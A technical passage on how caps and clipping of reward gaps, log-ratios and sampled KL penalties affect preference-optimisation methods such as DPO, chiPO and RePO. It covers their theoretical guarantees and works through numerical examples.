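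When the cap applies to the log-ratio in a policy-gradient method's score, a response beyond the cap still affects training. The method multiplies the gradient of each sampled response's log-probability by its score, which still includes a penalty of βτ when the log-ratio is 500. But the penalty is the same at 500 as at 10, so it no longer discourages the policy from moving further from the reference model.

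Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of e^(−50), while the reference model's responses have an average reward of 0.3. With β = 0.1 and no cap, a policy that always gives this response has a penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and scores −4, which is worse than the reference model's 0.3. With τ = 5, the penalty is only 0.5, so the same policy scores 0.5, which is better than the reference model. The total penalty can never exceed βτ, so if a policy can gain more reward than βτ, the penalty cannot outweigh that gain, however far the policy moves from the reference model.

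A smooth cap keeps some of the incentive. In a variant of their method that trains a separate reward model, Huang and colleagues penalise the probability ratio z = π/π_ref through z/(1 + ηz), which never exceeds 1/η. With η = 0.1, ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 count as 5, 9.1 and 9.9. The slope becomes very small for large ratios but never reaches zero.

### A bounded objective does not bound the policy

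The previous section showed that the DPO loss has no finite optimum when all labels favour the same response. With a cap of 2 on the gap, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.127 at Δ = 2 and stays there for every larger gap, so any gap of 2 or more is optimal, including an infinite one. Above the cap, the pair's gradient is zero, so it does not widen the gap further, but it also does not narrow the gap if something else widens it.

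Shared parameters can do exactly that. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works with a simplified policy in which a pair's gap is β·(v·δ). Here v is the vector of trainable parameters, and δ is the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. A gradient step of size s on pair i adds s·β·σ(−Δ_i)·δ_i to v. It follows that the gap of another pair, j, changes by

s · β² · σ(−Δ_i) · (δ_i · δ_j).

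This expression does not depend on whether pair j has passed its cap. Suppose δ_j points in the same direction as δ_i and is three times as long, so that Δ_j is always three times Δ_i. Pair j reaches the cap of 2 when Δ_i is only 0.67. Training on pair i continues until Δ_i reaches 2, and by then Δ_j is 6. At β = 0.1, that is 60 nats, three times the 20 nats that the cap seemed to allow.

If the two feature differences point in opposite directions, updates on pair i lower the gap of pair j. Once that gap drops below 2, pair j's own gradient returns and pushes it back up. The upper cap therefore sets a minimum target for each pair's gap but doesn't stop the gap from growing beyond it. IPO's loss slopes on both sides of its target, so it also pulls an excessive gap back down.

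The χPO theorem reflects the same limitation. Although the loss clips the gap, the theorem's error bound still contains V_max, the assumed limit on the gap for every policy under consideration. Huang and colleagues say that clipping can control V_max in practice, but to do so it would have to restrict the policies themselves. They concede that this may be impractical because it requires checking every pair of responses for every policy.

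In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address the problem with a different kind of cap. They multiply each implicit reward in the DPO gap by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under a recent snapshot of the policy, and clip this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as in PPO. They acknowledge that the difference in implicit rewards can still "grow without bound", because the clip limits only the change since the last snapshot. With ε = 0.2, the response's log-probability can rise by 0.18 nats per snapshot, or 18 nats over 100 snapshots. They therefore add a separate KL penalty towards the reference model.

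The clip may be weaker than the paper suggests, even within one step. It limits the multiplier but not the implicit reward next to it. When the multiplier reaches its limit, the implicit reward still changes with the policy, so the gradient does not vanish. The proof that each update stays small assumes that the ratios are already within the clipping range. An optional rule that stops the update when the average ratio has moved too far is probably a more reliable safeguard.

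A cap works better when the loss also has a term whose gradient the cap doesn't remove. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the fine-tuning of diffusion and flow models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It writes many training methods as one loss with three terms, which pull the model towards higher reward, the reference model and the previous policy. When PPO-style clipping takes effect on a sample, only the pull towards the reference model remains, so in this formulation a clipped sample moves the policy back towards that model.

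### One-sided caps

The simplest fix for the problem of misranked pairs is to drop the lower cap by replacing clip_c(Δ) with min(Δ, c). Well-separated pairs then stop contributing to the gradient, and misranked pairs keep their full weight.

*RePO* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) tests two losses of this kind. The first, also called RePO, is a hinge loss, max(0, c − Δ), which gives every pair below the threshold the same weight. The second, RePO++, keeps the sigmoid and uses −log σ( min(Δ − c, 0) ). Subtracting c inside the sigmoid raises the weight of every pair below the threshold. The table gives the weights for c = 2, without the common factor β.

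| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no cap | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| DPO, cap at −2 and 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| DPO, cap at 2 only | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0 |
| RePO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| RePO++ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0 |

RePO and RePO++ both improved modestly on DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 48.2% with DPO to 50.3% with RePO and 50.8% with RePO++. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it rose from 70.4% with DPO to 73.8% with RePO and 71.8% with RePO++. Wu and colleagues did not compare these losses with a two-sided cap, so the results support an upper cap but don't show how much adding a lower one would have hurt performance.

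The main RePO experiments don't use a reference model. The capped quantity is then the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. This difference does not start at zero, so a pair that the model already separates well can be above the threshold before training begins. With a threshold of 0.4, the share of pairs above it rose from 48% at step 200 of 467 to 58% at step 400, so less than half of the data was still producing gradients by then.

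An upper cap does not prevent overoptimisation if the threshold is high. As Wu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 1, the average margin between chosen and rejected responses grew, while win rates rose and then fell. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 during training improved the results. Wu and colleagues suggest that an undertrained model benefits from strong updates early on, and that a lower threshold later limits overfitting.

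One-sided caps still leave the loss flat above the threshold, so they do not pull a policy back either. Afanasyev and Iov use a penalty that does. For each token t of the rejected response it is proportional to

softplus( −log π(t|x) − δ )^p,

where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is a smooth version of max(0, z), and δ is here a threshold. Take δ = 5 and p = 2 as an illustration. A token with a log-probability of −1 has a penalty of 0.0003, and one with a log-probability of −10 has a penalty of 25. The gradient of the penalty raises the probability of tokens that have fallen too far. It depends on the token's probability under the policy alone, so a token that was already improbable under the reference model incurs the same penalty as one that training has suppressed.

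### Response length and the threshold

Capping the summed log-ratio of a T-token response at R is the same as capping its per-token average at R/T. A cap of 10 nats on the sum limits the average to 0.2 nats per token in a response of 50 tokens, 0.05 in one of 200 and 0.01 in one of 1,000.

A fixed cap on the sum therefore takes effect much sooner for long responses. With a cap of 10, the longest response stops contributing to the gradient after a change of 0.01 nats per token, while the shortest contributes until the change reaches 0.2 nats per token. Huang and colleagues limited responses to 200 tokens in their experiments. A threshold that worked at that length could be far too tight for a model that writes several thousand tokens of reasoning.

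A difference in length between the two responses also affects a cap on the reward gap. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token in both gains 0.05 nats. The log-ratios are 20 and 10, so the gap at β = 0.1 is 1. That is halfway to a cap of 2, even though every token gained the same amount. If the log-ratios were averaged over tokens, the gap would be zero.

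The RePO threshold of 0.4 nats per token corresponds to 80 nats for two responses of 200 tokens each. When Wu and colleagues adapt their loss to DPO, they replace the average log-probabilities with summed log-ratios. A threshold of 0.4 on the summed scale would stop training on a pair almost immediately, so developers have to retune it.

Averaging hides extreme tokens. In a 200-token response, one token with a log-ratio of −10 shifts the average by only 0.05. Capping each token's log-ratio before summing would limit that token's effect. A limit of 2.5 in either direction would leave most tokens unchanged, judging by the range Im and colleagues measured in a Llama model after DPO. But the sum over 200 tokens could still lie anywhere between −500 and 500, so capping individual tokens does little to bound the log-ratio of the whole response.

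## Which guarantees rely on a bounded range, and what do they assume?

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO, which caps the reward gap, finds a policy almost as good as any policy whose typical responses the training data cover well. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that the reward gap is bounded under every policy in the class. The link function contributes much more to the result than the cap.

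### Coverage of one policy or of all policies

Suppose the reference model generated both responses in every preference pair. A reward learned from the labels is then accurate on average over the reference model's responses, but it can be badly wrong about responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coverage coefficient measures how exposed a policy π is to such errors:

C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

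This coefficient is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference model. If the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, a policy that always answers A has a coefficient of about 1.1, and one that always answers B has a coefficient of 10. A policy that draws 16 responses from the reference model and keeps the best one has a coefficient of at most 16, because it cannot make any response more than 16 times as probable. Some papers, including *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), also use a stricter version, the largest ratio over all prompts and responses.

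A method has a single-policy guarantee if its shortfall against a comparator policy depends only on the comparator's own coefficient. The learned policy then can't be much worse than any well-covered policy, including the reference model. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coefficient in the class. For language models that coefficient is extremely large, because the class includes policies that concentrate on text the reference model almost never generates. According to Huang and colleagues, DPO has only an all-policy guarantee.

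The worst-case error of any method that learns from a fixed dataset depends on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent lower bound on this error for every method that uses only preference pairs sampled from the starting policy.

### What the link function of χPO changes

Huang and colleagues add a second penalty to the KL-regularised objective, based on the χ² divergence:

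D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 )² ],

where the average is over the reference model's responses. Expanding the square gives C(π) = 1 + 2·D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref), so the new penalty charges a policy for exactly the quantity that makes its learned reward unreliable. The policy maximises the average reward minus β times the χ² divergence and β times the KL divergence. The KL term is there for a technical reason. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of zero, and the formula that recovers a reward from a policy then fails.

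The rest of the derivation follows DPO. The reward equals the implicit reward of the optimal policy plus a term that depends only on the prompt:

r(x,y) = β · φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + Z(x), with φ(z) = z + log z.

Z(x) plays the role of DPO's normalising term and cancels between two responses to the same prompt. Writing z_w and z_l for the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the χPO loss is

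L = −E[ log σ( clip_{2R_max}( β·φ(z_w) − β·φ(z_l) ) ) ].

The extra z limits the optimal policy's probability ratio to about 1 + R_max/β, whereas the ratio can reach exp(R_max/β) under KL regularisation alone. With R_max = 1, these limits are 11 and 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 101 and about 3 × 10^43 at β = 0.01.

This difference is the main obstacle to proving a comparable guarantee for DPO. A policy class that contains DPO's optimal policy may have to include ratios close to exp(R_max/β), and its all-policy coefficient can then be just as large. Raising β shrinks the ratios but also keeps the policy near the reference model, even where the reward is well established. Huang and colleagues argue that β must fall as the dataset grows, or the policy stays too conservative, and that with a small β the exponential makes DPO's guarantee vacuous.

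One of their examples shows the effect with 100 preference pairs and four possible responses. The reference model gives a safe response a probability of 0.5, two rare responses 0.005 each, and a fourth response 0.49. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the first rare response, and 0 for the other two. In about 13% of datasets, neither rare response appears in any pair. In those datasets, a reward function that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses fits the labels exactly as well as the true one.

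If training settles on the wrong function, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response a probability of 60%, and the policy's true average reward is 0.20. With the same β, χPO gives that response a probability of about 3%, and the true average reward is 0.47. A policy that always gave the safe response would average 0.50.

DPO with β = 0.2 would score 0.42 here, so tuning β fixes much of the problem. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt to the example, on which a large β hurts performance because the useful difference in reward is small. Over both prompts, no choice of β makes DPO's error fall faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs, while χPO's error falls as 1/√n.

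A cap of 2 never takes effect in this comparison, because all rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1 and therefore no reward gap exceeds 1.

### The theorem

The guarantee for χPO rests on four assumptions.

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model.
- The true reward lies between 0 and R_max, where R_max is at least 1.
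- The policy class Π contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the combined χ² and KL penalty. This is realizability.
- For every policy in the class, every prompt and every pair of responses, the reward gap lies between −V_max and V_max.

Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and let π̂ be the policy that χPO learns from n pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all comparator policies π* at once, up to constant factors:

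J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max · e^(2R_max) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + β · C(π*) + V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / (β·n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The first term is the error of the learned reward on the comparator's responses. It falls as the dataset grows and rises with the comparator's coverage coefficient. The middle term is bias, which arises because the penalty makes a good policy look worse than it is if it differs from the reference model. The last term accounts for overoptimisation. It grows as β shrinks because a weak penalty lets the learned policy exploit errors in the reward.

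With the best β, the whole bound is of the same order as its first term, but the best β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without knowing C(π*) gives a bound with C(π*) outside the square root, which is four times as large when the comparator's coefficient is 16. For policies built from a class of bounded reward functions, Huang and colleagues prove that one value of β works for all comparators, but they have no way to find it from data.

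### Where the cap enters the proof

The true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so the true gap between two responses lies between −R_max and R_max. Clipping starts only at ±2R_max, so it never changes the optimal policy's gap and doesn't rule out that policy.

With a symmetric cap, the model's probabilities for the two possible labels still add up to one, so minimising the loss is still ordinary maximum likelihood. The one-sided cap min(Δ, c) makes them add up to less than one once a gap passes the threshold, so this step of the proof does not cover one-sided caps as it stands.

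A standard result then shows that the fitted label probabilities are close to the true ones, on average over pairs from the reference model. The proof has to turn this into a statement about gaps, which is harder because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. Gaps of 5 and 10 give probabilities that differ by less than 0.007. Since the true gap and the capped gap both have a limited range, the conversion costs only a finite factor. Lemma F.1 in the paper bounds the mean squared error of the capped gap, again over pairs from the reference model:

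ε² ≤ 128 · R_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

V_max does not appear in this bound, because a policy with a gap of 1,000 counts as having a gap of 2R_max.

The next step, Lemma F.2, shows that the learned policy is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implicit reward. The χ² penalty therefore applies to the policy even though training included no explicit penalty. But the lemma holds only for the uncapped implicit reward, so the proof must return to uncapped gaps.

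Lemma F.3 makes the return trip. The cap hides part of the error only on pairs whose learned gap lies beyond 2R_max. The true gap of such a pair is at most R_max, so even after capping, the error is at least R_max. Errors that large must be rare if the mean squared error is small, and by Markov's inequality they occur on at most a share ε²/R_max² of the pairs. The hidden part of each error is at most V_max. Moving from the reference model's responses to those of a policy π brings in the coverage coefficient, and the average error of the uncapped gap is at most

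(1 + V_max/R_max) · √( C(π) · ε² ).

Since ε is proportional to R_max, the product is proportional to R_max + V_max. The cap removes V_max from the estimation step but not from the final bound. This step also explains why the threshold is 2R_max. With a threshold of R_max, a capped pair might have no measurable error, and the argument that such pairs are rare would fail.

The last part of the proof uses the χ² penalty, which subtracts β·C(π̂)/2. The learned policy can overestimate its own reward by at most a·√C(π̂), where a depends on the estimation error, so the overestimate minus the penalty is at most a²/(2β) for any C(π̂). A KL penalty does not give this bound, because KL divergence can stay small when the coverage coefficient is large. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that becomes 22,000 times as probable as before, its coverage coefficient rises to about 220, but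 its KL divergence is only about 0.09.

### Does the theorem need the cap?

The proof probably does not need to bound the capped gap and then convert back to the uncapped one. The lemma that converts probabilities into gaps introduces a factor that is exponential in the range of the true gap but only linear in the range of the learned one. Applying it directly to the uncapped gap bounds the mean squared error by 32 · V_max² · e^(4R_max) · log(|Π|/δ)/n. The resulting guarantee has the same factor V_max · e^(2R_max) as the published theorem, with a smaller constant.

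If V_max is at most 2R_max, the cap never takes effect. Removing every policy with a gap larger than 2R_max would ensure this and keep the optimal policy, but doing so is impractical. Huang and colleagues therefore use the cap instead and expect it to improve performance, an empirical claim for which the theorem gives little support.

The cap is more useful when there is a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues describe a variant of their method that clips or rescales the reward to between 0 and R_max before training the policy. Together with a smoothed χ² penalty, this gives a bound with R_max in place of V_max.

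In the proof, a threshold below R_max can exclude the true preferences, which makes the theorem inapplicable. Setting the threshold too high only loosens the estimation step, in proportion to the threshold's size. When R_max is uncertain, it is therefore safer to err on the high side, although a very high threshold clips nothing.

### Capping each response's implicit reward

The optimal policy's implicit reward is r(x,y) − Z(x), where Z(x) is unknown. Restricting each implicit reward to the true reward's range, from 0 to R_max, can therefore exclude the optimal policy.

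Under DPO's link function, clipping can cause the loss of realizability that Huang and colleagues warn about. Suppose the reference model gives response A, with reward 0, a probability of 0.1, and response B, with reward 1, a probability of 0.9. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are −0.955 for A and 0.045 for B. Their difference is 1, which matches the true reward difference, and the implied preference for B is 73%. Clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1 changes them to 0 and 0.045. The implied preference for B falls to 51%, so the optimal policy is no longer a good fit under the clipped loss.

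Their objection is too strong for looser caps. Response probabilities sum to one under both models, so every prompt has at least one response with a ratio of 1 or more and at least one with a ratio of 1 or less. The optimal policy's implicit rewards therefore lie between −R_max and R_max in DPO, and between β − R_max and β + R_max in χPO. A symmetric cap at R_max + β would leave the optimal policy unchanged on every prompt and so preserve realizability, though its drawbacks for the gradient would remain. Choosing this cap takes no more knowledge of R_max than choosing the cap on the gap does.

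### The same assumption in online training

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, study a setting in which the model generates new responses during training and receives labels for them. Their algorithm, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages unfamiliar responses. It does not clip anything. Instead, the proof assumes that every policy in the class satisfies

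| log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) | ≤ V_max/β

for every prompt and response. This limits single log-ratios, whereas the χPO assumption limits gaps, but for DPO's link function the two are nearly the same. If all implicit rewards lie between −V_max and V_max, no gap exceeds 2V_max. Conversely, if no gap exceeds V_max, no single implicit reward does either, again because some response must have a ratio of at least 1 and some other a ratio of at most 1.

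After T rounds of labelling, XPO's shortfall in KL-regularised reward is, up to constants, at most

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ).

The coverability coefficient C_cov measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover all policies in the class. The reference model may cover them much less well, so C_cov can be far smaller than the coverage coefficients of an offline guarantee. The boundedness assumption alone gives only C_cov ≤ exp(V_max/β), which is about 5 × 10^8 for V_max = 1 and β = 0.05.

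Generating new responses does not help much without deliberate exploration. Xie and colleagues construct a two-response case where ordinary online DPO has a constant chance of missing the better response for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

### Preferences that no reward can explain

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, which can include cycles, Huang and colleagues look for a policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to guarantee finding one. In their counterexample, the reference model covers the best policy with a ratio of at most 2, yet every algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 on some problem, however many labels it gets.

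Their Iterative χPO works under a stronger coverage condition. It first uses the labels to fit a preference function with values from −1 to 1. In each of T rounds, it sets a response's reward to the preference for that response over a sample from the current policy, then updates the policy by least-squares regression. The regression target is the difference between two such rewards, so it lies between −2 and 2. The algorithm clips its prediction of that difference to between −4 and 4. As in χPO, the threshold is twice the largest possible true value.

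With the theorem's step size, the clipped prediction is the new reward gap plus T times the change in the gap since the last round. If T = 100 and a pair's current gap is 1, the prediction reaches 4 by the time the new gap is 1.03. The cap therefore takes effect after a very small step, but the gap can still grow well past 4 over many rounds.

The proof again assumes that all policies keep the uncapped prediction between −V_max and V_max. But here V_max affects only an error term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled response pairs grows. A developer can generate more pairs from the reference model without paying for labels, so a large V_max does less harm than in χPO.

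### How realistic the assumptions are

R_max is easier to judge when expressed as a level of agreement between people. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if rewards span a range of R_max, the expected agreement on any pair of responses is at most σ(R_max). The table shows this limit, the highest preference probability that a cap of 2R_max allows, and two exponential factors. The χPO bound implies a dataset size proportional to e^(4R_max), and some newer bounds contain e^(R_max).

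| R_max | Highest true agreement | Highest probability under the cap | e^(R_max) | e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 2.7 | 55 |
| 2 | 88% | 98.2% | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | 20 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 148 | 4.9 × 10^8 |

R_max = 1 is hard to defend for general use. Some prompts have a correct answer and an obviously useless one, and far more people will prefer the correct one than the 73% that R_max = 1 allows. R_max = 5 is more plausible, but the factor e^(4R_max) then makes the bound too loose to be useful for any real dataset. If some preferences are unanimous, no finite R_max is large enough.

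Part of the exponential dependence on R_max arises because labels carry little information about the size of a large gap. Nearly everyone picks the same response whether the gap is 5 or 10. Estimating the gap of a single pair to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 labels if the true gap is 1, 15,000 if it is 5, and 2.2 million if it is 10. The number of labels needed grows roughly as e^(R_max), so the larger exponent in the χPO theorem seems to come from the method of proof. The bound also assumes the largest possible gap for every pair, although two samples from the same model are usually much closer in quality.

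V_max is more troublesome because it has to hold for every policy in the class and every possible response, including nonsense. Suppose a policy has a log-ratio of 10 on just one response. With β = 0.05, the χPO implicit reward of that response is 0.05 · (e^10 + 10), or about 1,100, so any class containing this policy has a V_max of roughly 1,100 or more. The required dataset grows with V_max², which contributes a factor of over a million. V_max must cover such policies even though the training penalty discourages them.

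The size of the policy class adds to the problem. A model with a billion parameters stored in 16 bits can be in 2^(1.6 × 10^10) states, so log|Π| is about 1.1 × 10^10. With R_max = 1, V_max = 2, a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 10, a target error of 0.1 and the paper's constants, the bound requires about 10^19 preference pairs. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,900. Using a finer measure of the class than the number of its members would reduce the requirement, perhaps by a lot. As it stands, the theorem is useful for comparing how methods scale, but it cannot certify any particular model.

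Coverage limits the guarantee even if all the other assumptions hold. If a comparator's responses have an average log-ratio of 10, its coverage coefficient is at least e^10, or about 22,000. The theorem is therefore informative about fairly modest improvements on the reference model, such as the policy that keeps the best of 16 samples, but provides little information about larger departures.

The proof also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss in the class. Gradient descent may not find it, especially where the cap flattens the loss.

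Finally, the preference pairs often do not come from the reference model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI can compute the probabilities GPT-4 gave to those responses. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling the pairs from the model they are about to train.

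### Guarantees from 2026 with other assumptions

Barla and colleagues drop the requirement that developers know where the responses came from. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. To generate text, it combines the policies pessimistically, by adjusting their scores to a common scale and weighting each response by its lowest score. A response that scores high under only one policy therefore gets little probability.

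PEPO also needs a bounded range. Its proof restricts every policy in the ensemble to reward gaps between −2R_max and 2R_max, the same interval as the χPO cap. This is a constraint on the policies themselves, so V_max does not appear as a separate quantity. For a comparator with coverage coefficient C, measured against the unknown data distribution, the shortfall in KL-regularised reward is at most about

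√( C · e^(R_max) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

where |X| is the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses, and N the number of pairs. The bound requires no knowledge of C.

The bound's weakness is its dependence on |A|². The theorem gives each response its own parameter, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another. There are about 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for a language model. The theorem also requires an ensemble of about 3.5 · log(|X||A|²/δ) models, which here exceeds 16,000. Barla and colleagues got good results with two or three, so the theory can explain the idea behind PEPO but not its performance on language models.

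In the same simplified setting, the χPO bound grows with |A| and the PEPO bound with |A|², but the χPO bound grows faster with R_max. Barla and colleagues understate this difference by giving χPO's required sample size a factor of e^(2R_max). Squaring the error bound gives a factor of e^(4R_max), compared with e^(R_max) for PEPO.

A different way to reduce the exponential is to collect more informative labels. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that each pair also comes with a rating gap, a numerical estimate of how much better the chosen response is. A preference label hardly distinguishes a gap of 5 from one of 10, but a rating does. Their method ML-RDPO adds a squared-error term to the DPO loss that pulls the reward gap towards the rating gap. If the ratings equal the true gap plus Gaussian noise of variance s², the error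 is at most about

√( C_max · min{ e^(R_max) · R_max², R_max² + s² } · log(|Π|/δ) / N ).

With R_max = 5 and s² = 1, the minimum is 26 instead of about 3,700, so the bound requires roughly 140 times fewer pairs. The assumption about the ratings is strong, because errors do not average out when, for example, a rater consistently overrates long answers. A second method, RDPO, requires no assumption about how the rating errors arise. With a suitable weight on the ratings, its bound is never worse than DPO's by more than a constant factor, however inaccurate the ratings are.

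C_max in this bound is the largest coverage coefficient in the class, so this is an all-policy guarantee. Viano and colleagues replace C_max with the comparator's coefficient by adding a χ² term and assuming the data came from the reference model. They found that the χ² term can make training numerically unstable.

Viano and colleagues restrict the policy class to a bounded range in both of their proofs. For ML-RDPO, the reward gap must lie between −R_max and R_max. For RDPO, the same limits apply to the reward gap minus a scaled rating gap. In one set of experiments, they approximated the RDPO restriction with a penalty that rises linearly outside the interval, which improved results for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Unlike a cap, such a penalty pushes a gap that has left the interval back into it.

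Collecting new labels during training also shrinks the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) still assumes a bounded reward, but according to Viano and colleagues, its online method confines the exponential factor to terms that matter less as the data grow. For fixed datasets, Viano's and Barla's teams both cite a conjecture that the factor is unavoidable when preferences are the only labels.

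KL regularisation is compatible with single-policy guarantees, at least in simpler problems. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for learning KL-regularised bandits from a fixed dataset. A bandit is a problem in which the learner makes one choice and receives one reward. PEPO also keeps the KL-regularised objective. DPO's weakness thus seems to come from relying on its fitted reward for rarely sampled responses, which pessimism can correct without a χ² penalty.

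*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) replaces coverage of whole responses with coverage of single steps. In many reinforcement learning problems this is a much weaker requirement, because different sequences of actions pass through the same states. But a language model's state is the prompt plus all the text so far, so two responses share no state after their first difference, and covering the last step means covering the whole response. Xie and colleagues similarly note that their own coefficient has the same value for steps as for whole responses in a language model.

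## How much error does capping the sampled KL penalty introduce?

Clipping the log-ratio in a KL penalty changes the penalty by at most β times the average amount the clip cuts off, and more samples do not reduce this error. Developers use this penalty when they train with a separate reward model, subtracting β times the log-ratio from each sampled response's reward. The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, so developers estimate it from sampled responses. Sample code from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* uses each response's log-ratio as the estimate. Some developers then clip this number to between −τ and τ.

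In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He work out the error that clipping introduces and derive a rule for choosing the clipping threshold τ. The paper contains no experiments, so the rule is untested.

### Three sources of error

Suppose a developer draws n prompts, samples K responses to each, and averages

r̂(x,y) − β · clip_τ( ℓ(x,y) ),

where r̂ is the learned reward. The developer would like to know the average of r(x,y) − β·ℓ(x,y) over all prompts and responses, with the true reward r and no clip. Tang, Chen and He prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, these two numbers differ by at most

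(1 + 2βτ) · α + C · √L + β · E[ max(|ℓ(x,y)| − τ, 0) ],

where α = √( log(4/δ) / (2n) ) + √( log(4/δ) / (2nK) ).

The term with α is the sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average of independent numbers using only the width of their range, which is 1 + 2βτ here. Without the clip, the width is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. Extra responses to the same prompts shrink only the second square root in α, so the sampling error cannot reach zero unless the number of prompts also grows.

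The reward-shift error is C·√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution and C is the square root of a coverage coefficient that also accounts for a change in prompts. This term does not depend on τ.

The last term is the clipping error. It contains neither n nor K, because it measures the difference between two objectives rather than the noise in estimating one.

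In the earlier outlier example, one in every 1,000 of the policy's responses has a log-ratio of 500 and the rest have 1, so the true KL divergence is about 1.5. With 1,000 independent samples, the unclipped estimate has a standard error of 0.50, nearly all of it due to chance variation in how often the rare response appears. Clipping at τ = 10 reduces the standard error to 0.009 but makes the estimate average 1.01, which is 0.49 too low. The two estimates are therefore about equally inaccurate at this sample size. With 100,000 samples, the unclipped standard error falls to 0.05, while the clipped estimate is still 0.49 too low on average.

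Clipping nearly always makes the KL penalty too small and the policy's score too high. The policy rarely generates responses with very negative log-ratios, so the lower end of the clip can add at most e^(−τ) nats to the estimated KL divergence, or 0.00005 for τ = 10, while the upper end can subtract any amount. The score is most overstated for policies that have moved furthest from the reference model. In the earlier example of a policy that always gives one response with a log-ratio of 50, with β = 0.1 and τ = 5, clipping raises the score by 4.5 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

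### The rule for choosing τ

A higher threshold widens the range in the sampling term and shrinks the clipping term. Tang, Chen and He choose the τ that minimises the sum of the two:

B(τ) = (1 + 2βτ) · α + β · E[ max(|ℓ| − τ, 0) ].

1. Raising τ by a small amount h raises the sampling term by 2βα·h.
2. The same change lowers the clipping term by h·β for every response beyond the threshold and leaves it alone for the rest. On average the clipping term falls by β·P(|ℓ| > τ)·h.
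3. The slope of B is therefore 2βα − β·P(|ℓ| > τ).
4. The slope is zero where P(|ℓ| > τ) = 2α. As τ rises, fewer responses lie beyond it, so the slope can only increase and this point is a minimum.

The best threshold clips the largest 2α of log-ratio magnitudes. β multiplies both parts of the slope, so it cancels.

With n = 1,000, K = 4 and δ = 0.05, log(4/δ) is 4.38. The two square roots are 0.047 and 0.023, so α is about 0.070. The rule then clips about 560 of the 4,000 responses (14%). A developer would apply it by setting τ at the 86th percentile of the magnitudes.

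The share falls slowly as the sample grows. With four responses per prompt, it is 44% for 100 prompts, 14% for 1,000, 4.4% for 10,000 and 1.4% for 100,000. Spreading 4,000 responses over 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would reduce it from 14% to 9.4%. If every response takes the same compute and prompts add none, the bound is always lowest with one response per prompt. If processing a new prompt takes more compute than generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt, K, is the prompt's compute divided by the response's, raised to the power 2/3. Four responses are therefore optimal when the prompt takes eight times as much compute. Many reinforcement learning methods need several responses per prompt because they score each response against the others.

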